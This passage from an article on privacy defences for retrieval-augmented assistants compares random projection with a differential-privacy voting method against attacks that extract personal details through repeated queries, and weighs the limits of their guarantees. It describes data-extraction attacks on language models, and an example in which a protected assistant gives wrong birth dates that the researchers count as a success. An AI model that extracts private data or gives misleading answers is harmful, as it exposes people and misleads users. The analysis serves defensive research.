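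They compared this with Koga and colleagues' voting method by trying to extract personal details, such as names and addresses, from court judgments. In each attack, they could repeat the same question up to ten times. F1 measures how closely the answers to ordinary questions match the correct ones, with 100 as a perfect score.

| System | Llama3-1B: F1 / details leaked | Qwen3-4B: F1 / details leaked |
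| --- | --- | --- |
| No protection | 97.2 / 37.9% | 97.3 / 21.3% |
| Random projection | 66.7 / 2.2% | 95.4 / 2.1% |
| Voting, ε = 10 | 42.4 / 2.1% | 93.5 / 2.9% |

In these tests, the faster defence leaked about as little as the one with a formal guarantee, gave better answers and ran at the speed of an ordinary assistant. On a collection of web pages, it leaked 23 items, compared with 79 for the voting method at ε = 10 and 358 with no protection. Longer attacks of up to 200 questions recovered almost no passages.

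Some of this protection would help the company little. The details that Yao and colleagues counted were mostly names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses, which redaction already removes. The longer attacks counted as successful only if they recovered more than 1,200 words of a 1,500-word passage, but the team leader's secret fits in one sentence. The model still receives the retrieved passages in their original wording, so if the planner's question retrieves the health note, the answer can include the reason for the absence.

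In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, the protected assistant was asked which of two film directors was born first. It named the right one but gave wrong birth dates for both. Yao and colleagues count this as a success because it hides the real dates and may mislead an attacker. But a return date produced in the same way would also mislead a planner.

Their threat model also leaves out attackers who steal the embeddings or work out the matrix, and assumes that the system blocks anyone who repeats a question more than ten times. Critics usually object that such defences stop the attacks their designers tested but tend to fail against new ones. For example, Liu and colleagues' guard against copied runs of eight words stopped word-for-word copying but still let nearly half the hidden facts through in paraphrase. A differential privacy guarantee does not depend on the attack, so it also covers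 methods that nobody has invented yet.

That reply works only if ε is small. Zhang calculates that at ε = 1, no attack that tries to tell whether a document is in the index can have an AUC above 0.73. At ε = 10 the limit is 0.99995, which allows almost perfect success. The guarantee therefore does not ensure the AUCs near 0.5 that researchers measured at ε = 10, which are evidence only of how well the noise worked against the attacks they tried. A company that runs the voting method at ε = 10 is relying on tests, much like one that uses random projection. A single noisy count published at ε = 1 does not need such tests, because it can raise a 1% suspicion to at most 2.7%, whichever later model or colleague uses it.
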